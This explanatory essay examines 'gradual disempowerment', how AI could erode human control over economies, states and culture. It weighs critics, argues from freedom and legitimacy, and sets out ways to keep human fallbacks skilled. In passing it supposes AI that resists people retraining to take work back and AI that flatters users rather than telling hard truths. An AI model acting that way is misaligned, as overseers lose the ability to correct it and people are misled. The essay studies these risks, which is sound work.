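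The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they couldn't thrive without people taking part. People can also steer them directly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. According to the conference version of the paper, AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

People have power when their work is needed. On 1 October 2024, for example, about 45,000 dockworkers stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. Three days later they had an offer of a 62% pay rise over six years, and the contract they eventually signed restricts automation. The ports couldn't move containers without them, whereas the same strike at a fully automated port would stop very little.

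Governments depend on people too. A government funded by taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and at work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that one funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure that citizens were represented. This wouldn't necessarily happen. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its people to work.

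### Four reasons to hand over more

Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives for replacing people with AI: competition, scale, gaps in regulation, and a reluctance to train people for work that AI may soon do. These incentives could apply to a grocery distributor whose planners still approve every large order.

A distributor might require human approval for orders placed by AI, while a rival lets AI place orders without approval and cuts its prices by 2%. If the distributor's profit is 2% of its sales, matching those prices would eliminate that profit, so it comes under pressure to drop the approvals as well.

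AI is also quicker to scale up, which adds to the pressure. To handle twice as many orders, the distributor has to recruit planners and train them for months, while its rival can run more copies of its AI the same day.

The law also treats the two firms differently. A US employer pays $4,590 a year in payroll taxes on a planner earning $60,000 and has to follow rules on pay, safety and discrimination, but it owes no payroll tax on a copy of an AI model.

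Meanwhile, the local college closes its logistics course because students expect AI to take the jobs before they graduate. The distributor then can't find new planners, even if it is willing to pay for them. This can happen before AI is good enough to do the work, since it depends only on what students and colleges expect.

Nobody in this story wants people to lose control of the food supply, and each decision makes sense for whoever makes it.

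### How one loss leads to another

Governments could step in, for example by requiring human approval of large orders, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing people will use their money to influence laws and public opinion. If they succeed, they can replace more people and will have more money to spend on influence. Voters may not object if they have got used to cheaper groceries.

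Jan Kulveit expands on this in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), complaining that people who study one part of society often count on another part to fix the problem. States can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but all three would be relying less on people at the same time, so whichever one is expected to fix the problem would also be under more strain.

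A gradual loss of control could start in ordinary workplaces. Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, consider teams of people and AI whose work differs from what people alone would have valued. If these teams are also more efficient, they could win business from all-human teams, and a growing share of important work would no longer reflect human values.

But the economy, culture and state can also influence one another in ways that help people. The AI researcher Tom Davidson criticised the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, and one of the paper's authors objected that culture and the economy could easily pull each other away from human interests. Davidson replied that he couldn't see why an economy, culture and state that start out serving people wouldn't keep one another that way. Neither has shown which outcome is more likely. The links between the three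 explain how a loss of human influence could grow once it had begun, but not why it would begin.

### Richer, with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer be sure of getting what they need.

Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that people direct falls from 100% to 20%. People would still direct twice as much as before. If their share fell to 5%, they would direct half as much as before. Ports might then use most of their capacity for data centre equipment, and food importers would have to outbid AI-run companies for space on the ships.

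People would quickly notice absolute disempowerment, but relative disempowerment is easier to miss because living standards rise as it happens. Some people might happily accept it, but they could reverse that choice later only if humans were still able to regain control.

### What would make the loss permanent?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape its future. Permanent dependence would take away the ability to reset those goals.

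Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only if humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and also permanently loses every realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence alone nor a long interruption of control meets this standard.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe how much influence people have now on a scale from 0 to 1, and treat the probability that people will keep or recover their influence as a separate quantity. Current influence can be low even when the chance of recovering it is high. Chileans, for example, had little say over their government in 1980, but in 1988 they voted to end the dictatorship. The reverse could also happen, if a country's citizens still voted on everything while the skills and institutions they would need to change course disappeared. Sienicki and Sienicki don't put numbers on either quantity, and they insist that a claim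 of permanence needs its own evidence, beyond evidence of serious harm.

Losing the ability to manage without AI falls well short of losing control of it for good. Suppose a country has 10,000 people who can plan food deliveries without AI. It trains no more, and 5% of those who remain retire each year. If it would need 4,000 of them to keep shops supplied in an emergency, it has too few after 18 years. From then on, suddenly withdrawing the AI would do serious harm, but the country would still have almost 4,000 people who know the work. If 1,000 of them taught two trainees each while the AI kept running, it could soon have enough planners again. It would take 40 years or more for nearly everyone who learned the work without AI to be gone, and even then people could study old records or have the AI teach them.

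So for decades the country would be dependent but able to recover. The loss would be permanent only if something blocked retraining for as long as people wanted it. Price competition could do that if no company could afford the extra planners and no government would make every company pay for them. A government that no longer needed its citizens might refuse their demands for retraining. Or the AI might resist, which would be much closer to the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues set aside.

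To be permanent, the loss of control would also have to happen everywhere. One country whose people still planned its food supply could teach the others, just as Maersk restored access to its network from a single surviving server in Ghana. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's past resilience to its many parts, which don't all fail for the same reason. That protection weakens if every country buys AI from the same few suppliers and has to compete on price with countries that have dropped their human planners.

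Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect people to hand over a great deal of control to AI systems, but much less evidence that people could never take it back.

### Institutions that forget how to object

A government could also lose the ability to change course without anyone deciding that it should. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect dangers that build up out of sight.

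In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select and spread information amplify whatever gets attention, so governments spend more on emergencies. Analysts who would have studied slower dangers work on emergencies instead, and some leave because crises keep interrupting them. Officials also bypass human deliberation because it looks slow and expensive next to AI, and each time they do, the people they bypass lose some of their practice and standing. Eventually nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's goals, which someone set decades earlier.

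Suppose a food agency has 50 analysts who look for long-term risks. Each crisis pulls a fifth of the remaining analysts into emergency work, and half of those never return. After ten crises, the agency has about 17 analysts left, although nobody decided to cut the team. The analysts it lost are the people who would have warned the government that it was losing its planners.

Sahoo also simulated this process, and human capacity fell to a point of no return within 15 to 20 years. It took 25 to 35 years when people had formal ways to contest decisions and important problems were guaranteed some attention. These figures come from a mathematical model, not records of real institutions, so they are no guide to when this might happen.

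The "point of no return" is also less final than the phrase suggests. Sahoo writes that an institution could in theory rebuild its expertise, but that rational institutions won't pay to do so. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, the loss is permanent only if institutions remain unwilling forever.

A crisis can also push people to rebuild a fallback. The Iberian blackout, for example, prompted a call for more frequent restart tests. Regulators can also act before a failure, as New York's audit of utilities' AI shows.

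### Strikes, riots and backlash

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. When a technology threatens people's work or freedom, they organise against it, and their resistance may slow the technology or change its course. Jedlička thinks their scenario treats people as onlookers. He writes that it gives little space to revolt because it assumes that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

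His historical examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He expects some groups to depend on AI for their living and defend it, while others lose work or autonomy and fight it. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

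People may also act before the most advanced AI arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in which people who expect such AI react strongly enough to redirect its development. Their reaction to a forecast of disempowerment could then keep it from coming true.

Resistance of this kind would come early, while people could still do the work, and it has had some success. Like the dockworkers, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike while their employers still needed them, and in 2023 they won limits on the use of AI after nearly five months.

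The Luddites also acted early, when many people in England could still do the work by hand, but they lost. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent in troops. British workers later won the vote and stronger unions, partly because factories couldn't run without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers replaced by AI would face the same hostile state without that bargaining power.

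Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolution breaks out, seemingly from nowhere. By then, rebels who captured an automated port might not know how to run it. If its AI still obeyed orders, they could tell it to serve different people, which would restore human agency without ending the dependence. Otherwise, nobody could operate the port. Jedlička also concedes that governments might crush a revolt and fix a society's path permanently, and that societies can't count on correcting themselves when they face AI that is cleverer than people.

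Jedlička's point about differences between countries is a better answer to the claim that the loss of control would be permanent. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use it, so they are unlikely to hand over the same work to AI at the same time. But such differences can disappear. Jedlička describes how US railways once used more than twenty incompatible track gauges, until a single standard replaced them after the Civil War. Once countries had built their ports and warehouses around one kind of AI, they might find it as hard to go back to several kinds as the railways would have found it to go back to several gauges.

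### Kings and chief executives

Davidson mainly objects that power would probably concentrate among a few people rather than pass out of human control altogether. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own it, and governments can tax it. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most important states. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they are few enough to make a deal, so he asks why they would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves.

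The risk depends heavily on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend. Davidson thinks every human could lose power even if people solve alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. David Duvenaud, another author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, is far more pessimistic. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025, he gave a personal estimate of 70–80% for the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, and argued that people could lose control even with alignment solved.

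Replying to Davidson online, Kulveit doubted that people at the top would keep real power just because they kept their titles. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Similarly, if a government's AI served the government as an institution, a president might keep formal authority but end up approving whatever the AI proposed.

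Another reader objected that Britain's kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss. The history doesn't fully support either side, because the kings saw the danger and resisted, as Davidson would expect today's leaders to do, but still lost.

Leaders might also give up control knowingly. A co-author of the paper imagined a ruler who accepts a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Other rulers would then have to accept similar deals to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to stop might fail to agree on how to share the benefits.

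Davidson also argues that people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. In the example of the food planners, though, the country loses its fallback without any visible sign, since the shops are as full in year 19 as in year 17. The country can respond in time only if somebody keeps track of how many planners it has.

A stronger point is that an AI that follows instructions could train new planners and hand work back to them one district at a time, so even a late response might succeed. People would then stay dependent only if nobody with the power to order this handover wanted to do so.

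Davidson tried to build the best case for the scenario and found it more convincing than he expected. In his version, companies sell AI that flatters people because it is more popular than AI that tells them hard truths, and governments want flattery too. Leaders who could have acted never get the warning or dismiss it as an attack. He still doesn't think this is very likely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and employees would want honest AI for their own work.

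### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will displace people so thoroughly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but are nothing like a separate species. They expect people to stay in control, with supervising AI becoming a growing share of human work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect this to take decades. O'Reilly summarises their view as saying that adoption, rather than invention, sets the pace of change. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the process into steps. A laboratory invents language models, a company turns them into a product such as a code editor, and individuals start making simple apps with it. Only later do people change how they live and work to take advantage of the technology. Kapoor gives the example of radiologists, who are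 still in demand, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were uneasy that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new supporters. They wrote that a single product shouldn't change anyone's view of where AI is heading. The same goes for the much stronger models of 2026. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how fast AI's abilities have grown, but Narayanan and Kapoor mainly forecast how fast organisations will put those abilities to use.

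Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how quickly AI is taking over these systems. The driverless taxi company Waymo spent more than a decade on its technology before opening a fully driverless service to the public. By June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver (Skorburg, 2026, *Will AI Harm Us?*). In North America, AI advises electricity grid operators, but the operators still make the decisions. Both cases are consistent with slow adoption. The freight company C.H. Robinson is a much weaker fit because its AI agents already handle routine loads from the price quote to the bill. Adoption seems to be slowest where mistakes can kill people. That includes the electricity grid, which would be the hardest system for humans to regain control of.

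The prediction about supervision appears correct so far. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. The article also notes that the broader loss of influence remains a possibility that no one has measured.

A supervisor isn't necessarily in control. A reader's essay, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions that an executive like Apple's Tim Cook makes now. If that reading is right, he and Kulveit might agree about who will do the work but disagree about whether supervisors can still change its direction. Their ability to do so depends on whether they keep enough skill to judge the AI's decisions and whether anyone could replace the AI.

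Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that people could take back control. Suppose AI takes over food planning over five years, and the training of new planners stops at the start. If 5% of the remaining planners retire each year, about 77% will still be of working age at the end and could return after some practice. If the change takes 30 years, only about 21% will be. A slow change gives people longer to object and pass laws, but it leaves fewer people who could take over unless somebody keeps training planners.

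Skorburg argues that AI agents are currently too unreliable to take over the world. But most ways of making them reliable involve rebuilding human work to suit AI, and that worries him more than a rebellion. Waymo made driving easier for its cars by starting in a Phoenix suburb with new roads, a simple street grid and predictable sunshine. Warehouse companies can go further and redesign the building. Some already store goods in a solid block of bins with no aisles, and robots run across the top. If the robots stopped for good, the company would have to rebuild the warehouse before people could work in it, even if it had kept its skilled workers.

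## Is the trade worth making if the systems serve people well?

Many people might not mind if robots ran every food warehouse and nobody could take the work back, as long as the food kept coming. They want reliable electricity and ambulances, and have no wish to run either service.

### The price of keeping people in charge

Suppose AI dispatches a country's ambulances and saves 100 more lives a year than human dispatchers would. To keep its dispatchers in practice, the government has them handle a tenth of the calls. About 10 more people die each year as a result, and they never agreed to the policy.

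The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), warns against rule by algorithm but accepts that it has large benefits. Smart electricity grids make better use of renewable energy, and software can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities by giving biased officials less discretion. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks careful design might reduce those biases.

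Most people would also have little control to give up. Few households have ever had a say in how engineers balance the grid or how managers run a port. If AI replaced those engineers and managers, everyone else would still live with decisions they didn't make.

### Catching mistakes

Dispatchers who stay in practice save lives when the AI fails. Suppose a serious failure would kill 500 more people if the dispatchers were out of practice, and keeping them in practice causes 10 deaths a year. Practice then saves more lives than it loses if such failures happen more than once every 50 years on average. If they happen once every 200 years, practice prevents an average of only 2.5 deaths a year, fewer than the 10 it causes.

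So the more reliable the AI is, the weaker this reply becomes. But it takes a long time to find out how reliable a system is. A system that fails once in 50 years on average has an 82% chance of going ten years without a failure, and one that fails once in 200 years has a 95% chance, so ten good years would hardly help a government tell the two apart.

Even software that works perfectly might serve a goal that people come to reject. If it counts only deaths, for example, it may leave an old man with a broken hip in pain on the floor for hours. Better reliability won't correct that, so someone has to notice the problem, object and be able to change the goal.

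People in government also catch errors by disagreeing with one another. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who resist one another, and that the founders of the United States counted on this resistance to restrain concentrated power. Software that carries out every instruction immediately would remove it. But resistance can also protect bad practices, as it did at the Amazon warehouses where time records were reportedly altered to hide surplus staff.

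### Wanting to take part

People may also value having a say for its own sake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of preferences about AI agents, found that people's choices depended partly on trust and money, and partly on how much they valued taking part in the activity. They treated doing the work as separate from making the important decisions, so someone might hand over the work but keep the decisions.

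The value of taking part depends heavily on the activity. Many people enjoy cooking, but hardly anyone would miss adjusting a generator's output. In a power system, the part most worth keeping for its own sake is probably choosing the goals, such as whether homes or factories lose power first in a shortage. But the value of making such choices is limited, since a parent whose child needs insulin would hardly accept a less reliable supply in return for a vote on how to distribute it.

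People might also stop wanting a say after decades without one, like the characters in Forster's story who no longer cared to visit the surface. They could still have lost something. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected that if freedom meant only being able to do what you prefer, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. But people also stop wanting things for good reasons. Few people now miss grinding their own flour, for example.

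### A kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason for keeping control that doesn't depend on how often a system fails or how people feel about it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024), he defines freedom as "not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other", and he calls such subjection domination. Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors. Pettit objects that a person isn't free if a doorkeeper can shut those doors at will, even if the doorkeeper never does.

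The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods. As the master interferes with him less, the slave's life improves, but he is no freer. In a contrasting example from Pettit, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms and can hold him to them.

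On this view, a food system that people can redirect is like Bob, and one they can't redirect may be like the kind master, however well it feeds them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the argument to AI far more intelligent than people. He argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets, and that an AI with the power to harm people would dominate them even if it were certain never to want to harm them. He thinks a government's power is different because citizens can ultimately overthrow the government.

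In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that the same reasoning would give people grounds to hope that a perfectly good God doesn't exist. Parents also dominate their children, often rightly. Luck imagines future humans so corrupted by luxury that they set out to destroy alien civilisations, and argues that an AI able to stop them would be better than one that had to obey. He concludes that people should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nobody could stop them for the right reasons.

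This shows that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters, but it is a weaker reason to build such an AI, because people would have to choose it before knowing whether it was good, and Luck himself isn't confident that it would be. Parents also lose most of their power when their children grow up.

Other philosophers object that freedom from domination is just security against interference. If they are right, a kind master is a problem only because he might change, and the argument again depends on the chance of failure, as with the ambulances. Pettit replies that people can become more secure either because their master's character improves or because he has less power over them, and that only the second makes them freer.

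### Who is the master?

In Pettit's theory, only an agent can dominate people. A flood that closes a road limits what they can do but doesn't impose a will on them. If stock-ordering software has no will, it may be more like the flood. According to Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue for this reason that government by algorithm could reduce domination, since less would depend on an official's moods and biases. But they add that people must be able to hold whoever uses the software to account, or it may just transmit its creators' will.

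Hamilton is more worried about technology companies, which can use their algorithms to influence people who have little power over the companies. In most AI-run systems today, a supplier, an owner or a government is most likely to hold this kind of power. For example, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, its customers had no say.

Pettit suggests an "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear of intimidation, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book*. The equivalent for a business might be whether it can dispute a bill without worrying that its AI supplier will cut it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can weaken a master by limiting his power or by making people less dependent on him. A law could limit the supplier's power, while a fallback would make the business less dependent.

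But if the state restrains suppliers, citizens also need some control over the state. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) treats protecting citizens from one another and protecting them from the state as separate problems.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He argues that the state's coercive decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Relying on algorithms makes both harder, he says, so it threatens legitimacy even when it improves results.

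Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's "chaotic storage", in which software puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. Workers know this makes the warehouse more efficient, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears that governments could end up in a similar position by adopting one useful system after another.

Suppose an AI system allocates a river's water during a drought and cuts off one farm. If officials had instead used a published rule, such as the western American one that favours the oldest water rights, the farmer could at least check whether they had followed it. The AI might save more crops, but she might have no way to tell whether it has made a mistake about her farm. Danaher thinks she should be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the decision, though she needn't understand every detail. He doesn't think it's enough for her to know that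 the system usually gets good results.

Danaher doubts that human review would solve this. The reviewer may not understand the software either, and if only experts do, citizens have to trust the experts instead. A personal AI could explain the decision, but most people would depend on someone else to build it. He also notes that the people who understood chess best did not form the best human-computer teams, because they were too inclined to overrule the computer.

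*Legitimacy and automated decisions*, a reply to Danaher, describes a hypothetical queen who judges criminal cases and is harsher when she is hungry. Her verdicts become more accurate when she consults an adviser who never gives reasons, and more accurate still when she defers to the adviser whenever they disagree. If we would welcome this, we already accept less transparency in exchange for fewer wrongful convictions. Human judges may not be very transparent anyway. In one study, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

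That is a good answer to people who compare AI with an ideal judge. But in the story, trustworthy auditors have established that the adviser is more accurate than the queen. Without them, nobody would know whether to defer to the adviser. So the example supports deferring to AI only while someone can still check its results. The example also works better for guilt, which is a matter of fact, than for sharing out a river, where people may disagree about what a good result is.

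Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, makes a different objection. In his view, secrecy makes a human government illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the government's duties to the public. Software doesn't seem to have such duties, so critics of algocracy need another argument. One possible answer is that the officials who chose the software still have those duties even after handing over the decision.

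### People who have little say now

The right to examine a decision can be of little use in practice. *Legitimacy and automated decisions* gives the example of a city that holds a public meeting open to everyone, but in a place people can reach only by helicopter, which few can afford. Learning how an algorithm works also takes time and money, and the people most affected by it may have the least of both. If a welfare office published its code, most claimants would be no better able to challenge its decisions.

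Replacing a human official with AI may take nothing away from someone who already has no say, and fairer treatment would be a real gain for them. Danaher's later chapter *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* argues that rule by algorithm can be "both emancipatory and enslaving".

But people who have little or no say now can still hope to gain more, so they too have a reason to care whether human control remains possible. Pettit's supporters give the example of a colony that its empire mostly leaves alone. After independence, its new government interferes more than the empire did, yet most people would say the colony had become freer. If AI ran the colony's farms, ports and courts and nobody could redirect it, independence would change much less.

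### What an open choice is worth

Nobody knows how likely a permanent loss of control is, so it helps to ask how large the risk would have to be to justify giving up some benefits now. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a similar problem in conservation, whether to develop land now or preserve it for the time being. People who wait may learn more about what the land is worth and can still build later, but if they build and then regret it, they can't restore the wilderness.

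Economists call the value of what people learn by delaying a decision "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it exists only if the decision is irreversible, people are uncertain and they have a chance to learn more.

Suppose a country has to decide how much of its food system to hand over to AI, and there are two periods. Full delegation yields a benefit of 10 in each period if the AI is good, but the country can't reverse it. With probability p, the AI turns out to be bad and the second period yields −20. Partial delegation yields 7 a period and leaves the choice open.

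| Choice | First period | Second period, good AI | Second period, bad AI | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 10 | 10 | −20 | 20 − 30p |
| Partial delegation for good | 7 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Partial delegation, then an informed choice | 7 | 10 | 7 | 17 − 3p |

Full delegation is worse than permanent partial delegation when the risk p is above 0.20. If the country can learn whether the AI is good before the second period, full delegation is worse than waiting and then choosing when p is above about 0.11. At p = 0.15, for example, full delegation is worth 15.5, which is more than the 14 from permanent partial delegation but less than the 16.55 from waiting and then choosing.

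The most important assumption is that people learn in time. Waiting gives up 3 in the first period, and saves 27 if the AI is bad and people discover this before they commit. If they discovered it only half the time, waiting would beat immediate full delegation only when p was above about 0.22. But permanent partial delegation is already better than full delegation once p is above 0.20, so the chance to learn would no longer lower that threshold. Partial delegation therefore has to preserve people's ability to judge the AI. Even that won't help if the fault appears only under full delegation.

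The example also assumes that partial delegation keeps yielding 7. If competition from countries that had delegated everything cut that yield to 5, the threshold with learning would rise from 0.11 to 0.20. A longer future would lower the threshold. If the second period's result repeated for ten periods, it would fall from 0.11 to about 0.011, because waiting would still sacrifice 3 only once.

The total across periods doesn't show who gains and who loses. If each period is a generation, the people who choose full delegation get 10 instead of 7, and their children bear the risk. But if the benefits are lives saved, waiting means some people die now to protect others from a harm that may never happen.

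The country could avoid much of this conflict if it could delegate fully and still go back. It would get 10 in the first period, then 10 if the AI was good or 7 if it was bad, for an expected total of 20 − 3p before paying for the fallback. That beats waiting if the fallback costs less than 3, and beats irreversible delegation if it costs less than 27p. With a 5% risk that the AI is bad, a working fallback would be worth up to 1.35.

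## How can an organisation keep a human fallback that works?

A human fallback is worth paying for only if it works when the AI stops. Having employees who used to do the job is poor evidence that it will, since they may have lost the skill without anyone noticing. Nuclear power and aviation have faced this problem for decades, and both require people to have recent experience.

### Seven shifts a quarter

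Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, a US reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Before resuming, anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a full plant tour and shift handovers. Gan and Gan note that operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary.

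Seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, or about 11% of a full-time quarter. If a company required the same minimum practice of 20 planners, they would spend about 1,120 hours a quarter on it, roughly the time of two full-time employees. A reactor needs operators on shift anyway, so the rule adds little expense there, but the company would be paying planners to do work that its AI could do faster.

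Airline pilots have a much lower minimum practice requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly, and pilots may do them in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses this minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

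This rule doesn't specify that pilots fly by hand. A separate rule for commuter and charter flights, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualifications*, counts only takeoffs and landings that the pilot made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice predicted how well pilots flew by hand. This supports setting some minimum amount of practice, but it doesn't show that three landings are enough. Those landings also exercise little of the mental work that gave pilots the most trouble in the simulator.

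### What the auditors couldn't find out

Beyond this minimum, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered only advice. In its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the FAA called for more hand-flying but didn't require airlines to comply or ask them to record how much hand-flying took place.

Auditors from the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General visited nine randomly chosen airlines for *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) and found that only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

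Pilots' own accounts of how they fly are not enough to show whether they can still fly well by hand. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When they flew using only basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, depending on the manoeuvre, and they needed a 4 to meet FAA standards. Official checks could miss this weakness because they allowed some automation. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots turned on the autopilot as soon as they could during a check, to reduce the risk of a mistake.

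The FAA agreed to the auditors' recommendation on manual flying and pointed to a rule that would soon require more hand-flown training. The auditors replied that the FAA hadn't explained how it knew this would be enough.

The FAA issued a second alert in 2017 (Werfelman, *Maintaining Manual Skills*, 2017). The FAA's longer guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), encourages pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand. The guidance is voluntary and advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on validated scientific evidence".

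European airlines' policies on manual flying vary widely, according to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. Some require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA also only makes recommendations, but it is more cautious than the FAA about practising manual flying on commercial flights. It wants airlines to use flight data to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks.

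Collecting that data can discourage practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a small survey of about 23 airlines, in which some respondents said that pilots avoided flying by hand because they feared monitoring software would flag their deviations. That fear is understandable. About 30% of respondents admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. An organisation that wants people to practise, and to make mistakes while doing so, probably has to keep records of their practice from whoever decides on promotions.

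### From a target to a test

A practice floor in hours is a guess at how much practice people need. Gan and Gan start instead with the share of errors that staff have to detect without the automated checker, and work back to the skill this requires. They use the sensitivity index d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of bad items that staff flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that they flag. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. People who flag items at random have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d' is zero, however many errors they catch.

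Suppose a manager plants 100 errors among 100 sound items. A team catches 80 of the errors and wrongly flags 10 of the sound items. The team's d' is 0.842 + 1.282, or about 2.12. With the same d', it would catch only about 68% of the errors if it had to keep false alarms to 5%.

To detect 90% of errors with 5% false alarms, a team needs a d' (a measure of how well it can tell errors from correct output) of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. The skill it needs when no checker is running is d'² minus the 0.25 that people can pick up without special training, or about 8.3.

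| Errors to detect | False alarms allowed | d' needed | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.645 | 2.46 |
| 90% | 5% | 2.926 | 8.31 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.842 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 20% | 2.123 | 4.26 |

The organisation with the middling checker, which kept a skill of 2.46, would need about 3.4 times as much to detect 90%.

The reserve rule raises this target if help takes time to arrive. If skill fades by 15% per period and new training takes four periods to work, the team must start with a skill of about 13.5, enough to detect about 98% of errors, instead of 8.31. A team that scores exactly 90% on the day of the test would fall short during the outage.

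Small tests are also imprecise. With 100 planted errors and 100 sound items, a team that seems to detect half of all errors might really detect from about 31% to 69%. A test of this size can distinguish that team from one that detects 90%, but it can't reliably show a loss of skill over a single period. Adding sound items improves precision most, because few of them produce false alarms, which makes the false-alarm rate hard to estimate.

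A test that uses planted errors measures only how well people find the kinds of errors its designers thought of. If the checker fails because the work has changed, the people who replace it will also face unfamiliar cases, so the test needs to include some.

Gan and Gan also recommend testing the checker by itself on new cases. A falling score would show, before anyone declared an outage, that the checker had stopped working properly. In their model, the d'² of people using the checker should equal their unaided d'² plus the checker's own. If the combined d'² is lower than that sum, people may be deferring to the checker, or both may be noticing the same errors.

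### Switching the AI off on purpose

Spotting errors is only part of running a service. To learn how much of the work people can do, an organisation has to switch off the AI and let them try.

If the distributor that delivers 100 units a day with AI and 40 without it has ten equal depots, it could run one depot by hand for a day each quarter. That depot would deliver 4 units instead of 10, and the company's stores could supply the other 6. Over a year, the shortfall would be 24 units, less than 0.1% of the 36,500 the company normally delivers.

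The exercise could easily make the fallback look better than it is. The other nine depots can lend staff, which they couldn't do if the AI failed everywhere. Managers who know the date can put their best people on that shift. On the first day, staff may be working from a plan the AI made the night before, so a one-day exercise can miss the hardest part. Gan and Gan would have the organisation test whether it can keep meeting its target until help arrives.

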